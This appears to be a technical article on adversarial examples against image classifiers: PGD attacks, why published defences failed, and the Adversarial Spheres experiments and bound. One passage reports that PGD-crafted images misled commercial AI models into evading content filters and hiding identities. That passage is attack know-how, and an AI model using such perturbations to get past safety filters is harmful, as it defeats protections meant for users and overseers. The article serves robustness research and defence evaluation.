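# Broken defences against adversarial examples, and how counterexamples to their premises help to judge new ones

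## Adversarial examples, proposed defences and the premises behind them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model that handled the original correctly gets it wrong. The familiar examples are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers working on spam and malware filters already knew such inputs as evasion attacks and had studied them since at least 2004.

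A defence is any method meant to make a classifier resist such inputs. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that between fifty and a hundred defences were submitted to each recent round of the large machine-learning conferences. Many published defences were based on a theory of why adversarial examples exist and had high reported accuracy under attack, but failed once somebody aimed an attack at that particular method. The practical problem is how to recognise such a defence before relying on it.

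### What a defence promises

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the original input x and the altered input x′ in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel, but the attacker may change every pixel at once. Under ℓ2, it limits the straight-line distance between the two images, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values differ, which suits inputs made of yes-or-no features. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use to test many of these defences, a common ℓ∞ budget is ε = 0.031 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels.

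Such budgets rest on the assumption that a change this small leaves the input's true class unchanged, so a wrong answer is the model's mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and concede that real attackers need not limit their changes by a norm. A malware author, for example, cares whether the altered program still does its damage, however many bytes differ. The artificial test is still worth running because a model that fails against tiny, well-measured changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

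The budget is part of the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware filter, only attacks that make a malicious program look innocent matter, since nobody gains much from the reverse.

Most of the defences discussed here claim to resist a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold from this attacker only the random values that a defence draws at test time, and not the distribution they come from. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which is to assume that the opponent knows the mechanism and to keep only a small key secret. Carlini and colleagues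 require that the defender can easily replace any such secret after a leak, and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows the model can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. If the attack were perfect, this would equal

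$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

where f is the classifier, y the true label and D the distance. For most networks nobody can compute that quantity exactly, so evaluators run the attacks they have and count what survives. The result is an upper bound. A better attack can lower the figure and can never raise it, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look strong. Random testing is no substitute: as Carlini and colleagues work out, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion, whereas an attacker looks for the failure directly.

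### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It builds on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is older and needs less computation. Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient of a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. FGSM instead takes the gradient with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

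PGD does the same in many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection, which maps a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel separately.

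Suppose an image of a cat has three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), and a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2.2 and labels the image "cat" when the score is positive. The score here is 0.20, so the label is correct. The attack has a budget of ε = 0.05 and a step size of α = 0.03, and it starts at a random point inside the budget, as PGD commonly does.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
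|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Random start x⁰ | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| After the gradient step | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| After projection, x¹ | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient at the starting point is (−0.89, 0.45, −1.34). Its signs are (−, +, −), so the first and third pixels go down by 0.03 and the second goes up by 0.03. The first pixel is now 0.44, which is 0.06 from its original value and exceeds the budget of 0.05, so the projection moves it to 0.45. The classifier still outputs "cat". A second round gives (0.45, 0.44, 0.56) with a score of −0.06, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat", although no pixel has moved by more than 0.05 from its original value.

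In a real network the gradient changes from step to step, and an attack could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjectured from this that an attack that uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. The evidence came from ordinary networks and from networks trained on adversarial examples. It does not carry over to a network whose defence has interfered with the gradients. Researchers call this gradient masking when the gradients stop helping the attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

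### What it takes to break a defence

An attack breaks a defence if it stays within the defence's threat model and shows that robust accuracy is far below what the authors claimed. It is only fair to test the defence on the authors' own terms. If they claim resistance to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, finding adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 reveals something useful about the system but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, does not break the defence, because the authors claimed nothing about ℓ∞ changes. Without a stated threat model, there is either no claim to refute or one that anybody can refute by swapping the picture for another.

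A defence's threat model may not limit how long an attacker keeps trying. Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust.

A defence is robust if, for most inputs, no permitted change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. One successful method is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but no number of unsuccessful methods can establish it, because the next one may succeed. A mathematical proof can settle the claim for a given network and budget, which is why Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study. Without a proof, the evidence for robustness is that attacks have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into them.

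That is why the literature puts so much weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of it. Existing attacks were developed against existing defences, and their settings may suit a new one badly. Carlini and colleagues call a test against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". They advise anyone who has just built a defence to try as hard as possible to defeat it. Carlini says this seldom happens because an author who succeeds has destroyed six months of work and has nothing that a conference will publish.

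### The argument behind most proposals

Most proposed defences come with an argument in three parts, though few papers set it out in this form:

1. Cause C produces adversarial examples.
2. The method removes C.
3. The evaluation would have exposed a failure.

From here on, "premise" means the claim about the cause. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) contains all three parts. It takes its premise from Goodfellow and colleagues, who held that networks are vulnerable because they respond too linearly to their inputs. The remedy is to replace the plain numbers the network receives with strings of bits. The workshop version divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten levels and encodes each pixel as ten bits, so that 0.13 becomes 0111111111 and 0.66 becomes 0000001111. A small change to a pixel has no effect unless it crosses a boundary between levels, which flips a bit. Because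 each bit has its own weight in the network, the response to a steadily brightening pixel changes in steps that can differ in height and direction. To support the claim that this removes the cause, the paper compares pictures of the decision boundary with and without the encoding and finds that the boundary is less straight with it.

Ordinary PGD does not run on such a network because gradients cannot pass through a staircase function, so the researchers wrote two attacks of their own to evaluate it. The stronger one lets the bits take intermediate values during the search and converts them back to permitted strings at the end. When the researchers used this attack both to train and to test the network, it had 79.16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best previous figure was 50.00%. The work was careful, with a stated mechanism, a white-box threat model and a purpose-built attack, but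 Athalye and colleagues then cut the figure to 30% with a different attack.

In this case the evaluation was at fault, whether or not the linear account is right. The three claims can fail separately, and a method can still work after the premise that suggested it has been refuted. Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. They generated adversarial examples with FGSM during training and taught the network to classify them correctly. On handwritten digits this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test was weak by later standards, because it used the same single-step attack that supplied the training examples. Mądry and colleagues kept the training but replaced FGSM with PGD, for reasons that don't depend on linearity. They describe training as choosing weights to minimise the worst loss that an attacker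 can cause within the budget. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for that version. Refuting a premise therefore removes a reason to trust a defence, but the defence itself still has to be tested.

### The premises

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) lists the explanations of adversarial examples that were current at the time, and the list is still a good guide to the assumptions behind defences.

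The linearity explanation has the clearest arithmetic. In the three-pixel example, using the whole budget can move the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.30. In general, if the weights have average size m and the input has n values, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a linear score by εmn, so the possible change grows with the number of values even though the budget for each stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight of 2 and the same ε, the score could move by about 307. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), most people at the time thought deep networks were highly non-linear, so the explanation was unexpected. The main evidence for it was that FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, works so well. This suggests that linearity creates adversarial examples, but it shows only that a linear approximation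 is enough to find them.

Later measurements count against the strict form of the premise. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion may be premature, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, so the network can still be close to linear along a path that crosses many of them.

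The premise about singular values concerns how much a network can stretch differences between inputs. A layer has Lipschitz constant K if two inputs at distance d always produce outputs at most Kd apart. For a linear layer measured in ℓ2, the smallest such K is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Ten layers that each double a difference could turn a perturbation of size 0.01 into one larger than 10. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) hold the constant of each linear, convolutional and aggregation layer below 1 by keeping the weight matrices close to tight frames, which generalise rotation matrices to non-square matrices. They report that networks with this constraint are more robust than the same networks without it. The reasoning about stretching is mathematically sound, but a small change in output can still flip the label if the network's scores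 for two classes are close.

Gilmer and colleagues cite *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) for the hypothesis that networks may be more robust with a different non-linearity, the function that each unit applies to its summed input.

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and act on its input. One family, known as purification, rests on the premise that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, trained to imitate ordinary images, to move a suspect input back towards the manifold before it reaches the classifier. Attacks that took the generative model into account removed much of the robustness claimed for both. Detectors rest on the premise that tampering leaves statistical traces, and they reject inputs with such traces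 instead of classifying them. (This premise is about the properties of adversarial examples rather than their origin, but it has the same role in the argument.) One detector uses the distances between an input and its neighbours. Randomised defences rely on unpredictability. One of them rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 331 pixels and pads it with zeros at random, so that the attacker cannot know exactly what the network will receive. An attacker can overcome this by averaging over many random draws.

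Gilmer and colleagues observe that the explanations on their list all trace adversarial examples to a flaw in the model or its training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) later proposed, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, and take the two labels to be y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if f(x) is positively correlated with y on average. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Some features are useful but not robust, and training that rewards only accuracy does not penalise a model for using them. On this account, an adversarial perturbation makes these features indicate the wrong label, although they are good evidence on unaltered inputs.

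In their most telling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it a randomly chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog that the classifier now called "cat", for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the new labels are wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the classes in ordinary images. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises in this way, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran of adversarial examples that exploit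 no such features.

For each premise, the table lists the defences built on it and a testable consequence that should hold if the premise is the whole explanation.

| Premise | Defences built on it | What should then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Networks respond too linearly | Thermometer encoding | The loss rises at a steady rate on the way from an image to its adversarial version |
| Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | No adversarial examples exist among inputs that the data distribution can produce |
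| Weight matrices have large singular values | Parseval networks | Networks that do not stretch differences have no adversarial examples |
| The network uses the wrong non-linearity | Dense associative memory | A network with a non-linearity suited to the task has none |
| Tampering leaves statistical traces | Detectors | Some test separates adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, including ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong |
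| The attacker can predict the computation | Randomised inputs | No single perturbation works for most random draws |
| Models use predictive but fragile features | Adversarial training, reinterpreted; training data stripped of such features | A network can learn the classes from perturbations alone |

Ilyas and colleagues tested the last consequence themselves before proposing their explanation. For most of the other consequences, the defence came before the test. Gilmer and colleagues argue that their simple artificial dataset is a counterexample to many of the earlier premises, and suggest that this could explain why defences built on those premises later failed.

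### The record of re-evaluations

Several times researchers have taken a batch of published defences and attacked them all. The counts are these:

- 2016–17: six papers from these two years appear among the seventeen that Carlini and colleagues cite for faulty or incomplete defence evaluations. In the largest batch, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.
- 2018: Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were of no use to an attacker; six of those broke completely and one partly.
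- 2020: Carlini and three co-workers examined thirteen defences and broke all thirteen. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack by the defence's own authors.

These samples were not random. The thirteen were defences "that looked interesting" to the people who attacked them, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. The change between 2018 and 2020 is still informative, because authors had begun to attack their own work, as others had urged, yet according to Carlini the defences kept failing in the same way.

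Testing has since become more uniform. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refinements of PGD, as a popular benchmark. Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against publicly available image encoders, and the resulting images also misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade a content filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They did not re-test published defences, so their result does not change the counts above.

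### An order of steps for judging a defence

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first three need little more than reading and a small constructed dataset. They can remove the reasons for believing that a defence works, but only an attack can show that it is broken.

1. Find the premise. Write down the claimed cause, how the method removes it, and the exact promise: which norm, which ε, what the attacker knows, what robust accuracy.
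2. Test the premise where the answer is known, on a problem simple enough that one can calculate which inputs are adversarial and why.
3. Ask what else the claim would imply. A method that did what its authors believe might also have to do something that nobody has managed.
4. Check the gradients. If single-step attacks beat PGD, or if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, the defence is probably hiding adversarial examples instead of removing them.
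5. Build an attack for this defence, starting from the reason why the existing ones fail on it.
6. Test that attack. With an unlimited budget it should succeed on every input, since it could then replace the picture altogether; if it does not, the fault lies in the attack, and its failure at small ε says nothing in the defence's favour.

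## Testing a premise on two concentric spheres

Premises about adversarial examples are hard to test on photographs because nobody can exactly define the set of all possible photographs of, say, cats. Gilmer and colleagues therefore built a classification problem in which they knew the exact data distribution and the right answer for every point. The task is to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. An early version of the work appeared at a 2018 conference workshop as *Adversarial Spheres*, and later papers use that name for the dataset.

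### The dataset

An input is a list of n numbers, just as a picture is a list of pixel values. Its norm is its distance from the origin, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Every input in the dataset has a norm of 1 (the inner sphere) or R = 1.3 (the outer sphere). The two classes are equally likely, and so are all directions. Dividing n independent values from a normal distribution by their norm gives an inner point, and multiplying that point by 1.3 gives an outer point. The researchers call the choice of 1.3 "a bit arbitrary" and did not study how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

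An input's norm determines its correct label, so anyone can compute the label for any input, including one an attacker produced. The boundary with the widest margin between the classes is a sphere of radius 1.15, halfway between the two. The data manifold is exactly the two surfaces, and no point on a sphere is more typical of its class than any other. The researchers can also change n while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with photographs.

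A program that compares a point's norm with 1.15 classifies all of this data correctly. So if a trained network has adversarial examples here, overlapping classes or ambiguous labels cannot be the cause.

### An attack that stays on the manifold

Ordinary PGD keeps the altered input within a distance ε of the original, and most of the points it reaches lie on neither sphere. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to know whether errors also exist on the spheres themselves, so their manifold attack instead requires the altered input to have the same norm as the original. It takes a gradient step that makes the wrong class more probable and then rescales the result to the original norm.

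The point x = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has norm 1, so it lies on the inner sphere. If a gradient step adds 0.1 to the third coordinate, the new point (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) has norm 1.005 and lies slightly outside the sphere. Dividing it by 1.005 gives (0.597, 0.796, 0.100), which is back on the sphere.

The rescaling guarantees that the true label has not changed, however far the point has moved. With photographs, an evaluator can only assume this. The altered point also has the same probability density as the original, because the density is constant over each sphere.

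The researchers ran the attack in two ways. In one, it stopped at the first misclassified point, which gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. In the other, it continued until it could not make the wrong class any more probable, no matter how far it moved from the starting point. The estimated distances are, if anything, too large, because PGD may miss the nearest error.

### A network with no errors in 20 million samples

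The first experiment used n = 500 and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training used 50 new points at each of a million steps, 50 million in total, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. The researchers then drew 10 million new points from each sphere, and the network classified all 20 million correctly.

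The manifold attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from the random starting point. That is close, since two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. Random sampling had missed these errors because they take up so little of the sphere.

Errors off the manifold were closer. When the researchers searched the space between the spheres, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere was on average 0.08 away and had a norm of 1.07. The ideal boundary is 0.15 away, so in the worst direction the network's boundary was about half as far as it should have been. Elsewhere it was much too far out, and the network confidently assigned some points with norms above 2 to the inner sphere.

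The usual picture of the boundary, a flat slice through the space along two random directions, shows none of this. The network's boundary on that slice is close to the ideal circle. On a slice along two directions that the attack found, the network misclassifies the whole circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Both pictures are accurate, but a random slice will almost never look like the second one.

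The effect depends on the dimension. With n = 2 and only 100 training points, testing the same kind of network on a dense grid of points revealed no errors on either circle. In the revised paper, the attack found no errors when n was below 100. In an earlier version, about 60 was the highest dimension at which the researchers could train such a network to that standard.

### A network whose errors can be calculated

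Nobody can write down the boundary of a ReLU network of this size in a useful form. The researchers therefore also studied a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer and squares the value at each hidden unit. Its score is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w\sum_{j=1}^{h}(W_1x)_j^2 + b,$$

where W₁ is the weight matrix, h the number of hidden units, and w and b are two learned numbers. A positive score means "outer sphere".

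Any matrix can be factored into a rotation, a stretch along each axis by a singular value sᵢ, and another rotation. The last rotation does not affect a sum of squares. If z is the input after the first rotation, the score becomes w Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b. Setting this to zero and dividing by −b gives the boundary

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{w s_i^2}{-b}.$$

When the coefficients are positive, the decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with a half-length of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network classifies every point correctly if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres.

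On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum on the left is a weighted average of the coefficients. If no αᵢ exceeds 1, the average cannot exceed 1, and the network makes no errors there. If any αᵢ exceeds 1, the network misclassifies the points where axis i meets the sphere, along with nearby points. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R² = 1.69, so the sum is at least 1 if every αᵢ is at least 1/R², or about 0.592. The network therefore has perfect accuracy if and only if every coefficient lies in [1/R², 1]. With n = 500, checking the 500 coefficients is enough to determine whether the network makes any errors on the spheres, without running an attack.

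Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on the same unlimited supply of points as the ReLU network. All 500 coefficients ended up inside the interval. When they trained it on a fixed set of a million points instead, it again made no errors in 20 million random samples, but 394 of the 500 coefficients were outside the interval. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹. (The text and the caption to the histogram of coefficients disagree on the details, so these figures are best read as "most coefficients wrong, and an error rate far too small to measure by sampling".)

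A network with most of its coefficients wrong can be this accurate because a random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the 500 axes. The weighted average of the coefficients is therefore close to their plain average, and only the plain average has to be right.

An extreme case makes this easy to check. Let half of the coefficients be 1.2 and the other half 0.392, so that every one of them is outside the interval but their mean is 0.796, the middle of it. To estimate the error rate on the inner sphere, write the random point as a vector u of independent normal values divided by its norm. The network errs when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This is a sum of many independent terms, so the central limit theorem treats it as roughly normal, with mean and variance

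$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(\alpha_i-1), \qquad s^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\alpha_i-1)^2,$$

and the error rate is about 1 − Φ(−m/s), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. (The paper's main text prints the formula for s² as if it were s and loses a minus sign; its appendix has both right.) In this example m = −102 and s is about 14.3, so an error requires a deviation of more than seven standard deviations. That is less than one error in a billion samples, and the outer sphere gives the same result.

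A typical inner point has half of its squared length on the axes with coefficient 1.2. To push the weighted average above 1, an attacker has to raise this share to about 75%, which takes a rotation of 15 degrees and moves the point by about 0.26. So a network that errs less than once in a billion samples still misclassifies some point within 0.26 of nearly every inner point.

The central limit theorem is least reliable for such rare events. The researchers admit this and add that their estimates were close to the measured error rate whenever errors were frequent enough to measure. The criterion for the coefficients does not depend on the approximation.

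Two further experiments examined how the wrong coefficients arise. In the first, the researchers started the network at a perfect solution, with every coefficient inside the interval, and trained it further. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. The training objective rewards more confident answers on typical points, so it kept improving while the network lost its perfect accuracy.

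The second experiment used a network with 1,000 hidden units and inputs of 2,000 dimensions. Such a network can respond to at most 1,000 directions. The coefficients for the other directions are zero, far below the 0.592 needed to avoid errors on the outer sphere, so the network must make errors there. Yet its estimated error rates were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network can be much too small for the task and still look perfect when tested on random samples.

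### Why rare errors are close to everything

These experiments tested particular networks, but the paper's theorem covers every classifier, however it is built or trained. Let the error set E be the inner-sphere points that the model misclassifies, μ(E) the share of the inner sphere that E covers, and d(E) the average distance from a random inner-sphere point to the nearest point of E. The theorem limits how large d(E) can be for a given μ(E).

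The proof starts with the shape that keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else. This is a spherical cap, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut removes, like the region around a pole. It follows from the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, which *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) credits to Paul Lévy. *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (Barnes, Özgür and Wu, 2018) states the inequality in terms of neighbourhoods. The t-neighbourhood A_t of a set A contains every point of the sphere within distance t of A, and μ is the share of the sphere that a set covers. If a cap C has μ(C) = μ(A), then μ(A_t) ≥ μ(C_t) for every t, so no other set of the same size has a smaller neighbourhood than a cap.

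A short calculation turns this into a statement about average distance. The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds t. Hence, for a cap C with the same measure as E,

$$d(E) = \int_0^\infty \big(1-\mu(E_t)\big)\,dt \;\le\; \int_0^\infty \big(1-\mu(C_t)\big)\,dt = d(C).$$

A typical point is closer to the nearest error when a classifier's errors lie in scattered patches or thin filaments than when errors of the same total size form a single cap. An upper limit on this distance for caps therefore holds for every error set of the same size.

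The distance to a cap depends on the dimension n. We can put the pole of the cap on the first axis. For large n, the first coordinate x₁ of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. With n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.045, so about 95% of the sphere lies in a narrow band around the equator, with x₁ between −0.088 and 0.088. Because the sphere is symmetric, the same is true for any other pole.

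A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere contains the points with x₁ > h, where h is the height that a random point exceeds with probability μ. This gives h = Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A point at height x₁ below the edge of the cap has to travel a distance of about h − x₁ to reach it, as long as both heights are small. Since x₁ is zero on average, the average distance is about h. (Points already inside the cap count as distance zero, which hardly changes the average when μ is small.) Therefore

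$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The published proof multiplies the distance by √2, but the curve plotted in the same paper omits this factor. Gilmer and colleagues checked the curve by sampling a million points and averaging their distances to actual caps. The results closely matched the curve, so the version without the √2 is the one to use.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(0.99)/√500 = 2.326/22.36 ≈ 0.104. On a sphere in three dimensions, a random point is on average about 1.19 away from a cap that covers 1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers the same share reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

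The table gives the largest possible average distance for other error rates and dimensions.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.106 | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.134 | 0.060 |

The distance an attacker has to go increases very slowly as the error rate falls. To double it from 0.104 to 0.208 at n = 500, a classifier has to make about 6,000 times fewer mistakes, which means an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. This is because the share of the sphere above height h shrinks roughly like e^(−nh²/2), so each equal gain in distance requires dividing the error rate by a larger factor than the one before.

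Ball gives a version of this for large sets. If a set covers half of the sphere, the fraction of the sphere farther than t from it is about e^(−nt²/2). With n = 500 and t = 0.2, that is about one point in 22,000. He comments that the measure and the metric on the sphere "don't match", because a region can contain almost none of the sphere's points and still be close to nearly all of them.

### How close trained networks come to the limit

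The theorem gives the best possible arrangement of errors, but a trained network might do far worse, for example by spreading its errors all over the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues compared three networks with the limit at n = 500: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and over 29 million parameters. They trained each network on sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points, and on an unlimited number of points. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from 100,000 random samples, and the average distance by running the manifold attack from 100 points for 1,000 steps each.

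The measurements lay close to the theoretical curve for all three networks. Some lay slightly above it, which is impossible for the true values; the researchers attributed this to sampling noise and to PGD missing the nearest error. They had not expected such different networks to come so close to the optimum. The shape of the quadratic network's errors partly explains its result. Its errors on the inner sphere are the parts that lie outside an ellipsoid, and these join into one region when two or more coefficients exceed 1. Nobody has such a description for the ReLU networks.

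If a network is already near the limit, its boundary has no special weakness to repair, and a better design can move the errors farther away only by reducing the error rate. However, this comparison covers only error rates high enough to detect with 100,000 samples. The fully trained ReLU network's error rate was too low for that, and its agreement with the limit seems looser. It made no errors on 10 million samples from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. At that rate a cap would be 0.22 away on average, and at any lower rate it would be farther. If the reported distance of 0.18 applies to the inner sphere, this network's errors were closer than they had to be.

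The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Unlimited data produced such a classifier in the quadratic case, and one that computes the norm is another. Gilmer and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as reducing one question to another. It explains why a model that makes some errors on the sphere has errors close to most points, but leaves open why the model makes any errors.

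### Which premises fail on the spheres

The clearest casualty is the premise that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, on which purification defences rest. If it were true in general, the manifold attack would have found nothing. It found errors near typical points, and each of them is an input that the data distribution can produce, with the same density as any other point on its sphere. (The error set as a whole has a tiny probability because it is small, and not because the points in it are unusual.)

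The premise has some value here, since the errors off the manifold were about twice as close as those on it. A perfect purifier would move every altered input to the nearest point on the nearer sphere. For the ReLU network, this would remove the errors at a distance of 0.08 and leave those at 0.18, so an attacker would need roughly twice the perturbation, a real gain but much less than the premise implies.

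According to several other premises, adversarial examples come from the network's design, such as its use of the wrong non-linearity. Squaring is the ideal non-linearity for a task that depends only on a sum of squares, and the quadratic network can represent a perfect solution. It still had adversarial examples after training on a million points but had none with unlimited data, so the amount of data made the difference.

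The quadratic network also counts against the premise about large singular values. Its boundary depends only on the ratios αᵢ = wsᵢ²/(−b). Dividing every singular value by 10 and b by 100 leaves these ratios unchanged, and therefore every decision of the network. The same kind of rescaling can make the singular values arbitrarily small without changing any adversarial example. Limiting them can help only if it also leads training to a different boundary.

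The case against the linearity premise is less direct. The quadratic network's score follows a parabola along any straight line, so it is not linear. But a short stretch of a parabola is nearly straight, and someone who holds that networks are "too linear" could reply that this is enough to explain adversarial examples. The theorem is the better argument because it applies to every classifier, however curved its boundary. If a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, a random point on that sphere is on average within about 0.104 of the nearest error.

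Detectors assume instead that a tampered input carries some identifying mark. On the spheres, an attacked input has no such general mark. It has the same norm and density as an ordinary input, and a random draw could have produced it. Its position among the errors is also typical. If the errors form a cap covering 1% of the sphere at n = 500, the cap begins at height 0.104 and half of its points lie below 0.115. Most random errors are therefore close to the cap's edge, where an attack that stops at the first error also ends up. A detector could still learn which region this particular network gets wrong and reject every input in it. But it would then be detecting the network's mistakes, whether or not anyone had tampered with the input, and a designer who could do that reliably could correct them.

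The experiments on the spheres leave other premises untested. They involved no randomised defence, so they are no evidence about whether unpredictability protects a network. They were also not designed to test the fragile-features account of Ilyas and colleagues, which came a year later.

Gilmer and colleagues say it is unclear whether anything like their theorem holds for images. If a similar principle does apply, they write, this "could explain why fixing the adversarial example problem has been so difficult". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

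### Later work on the same spheres

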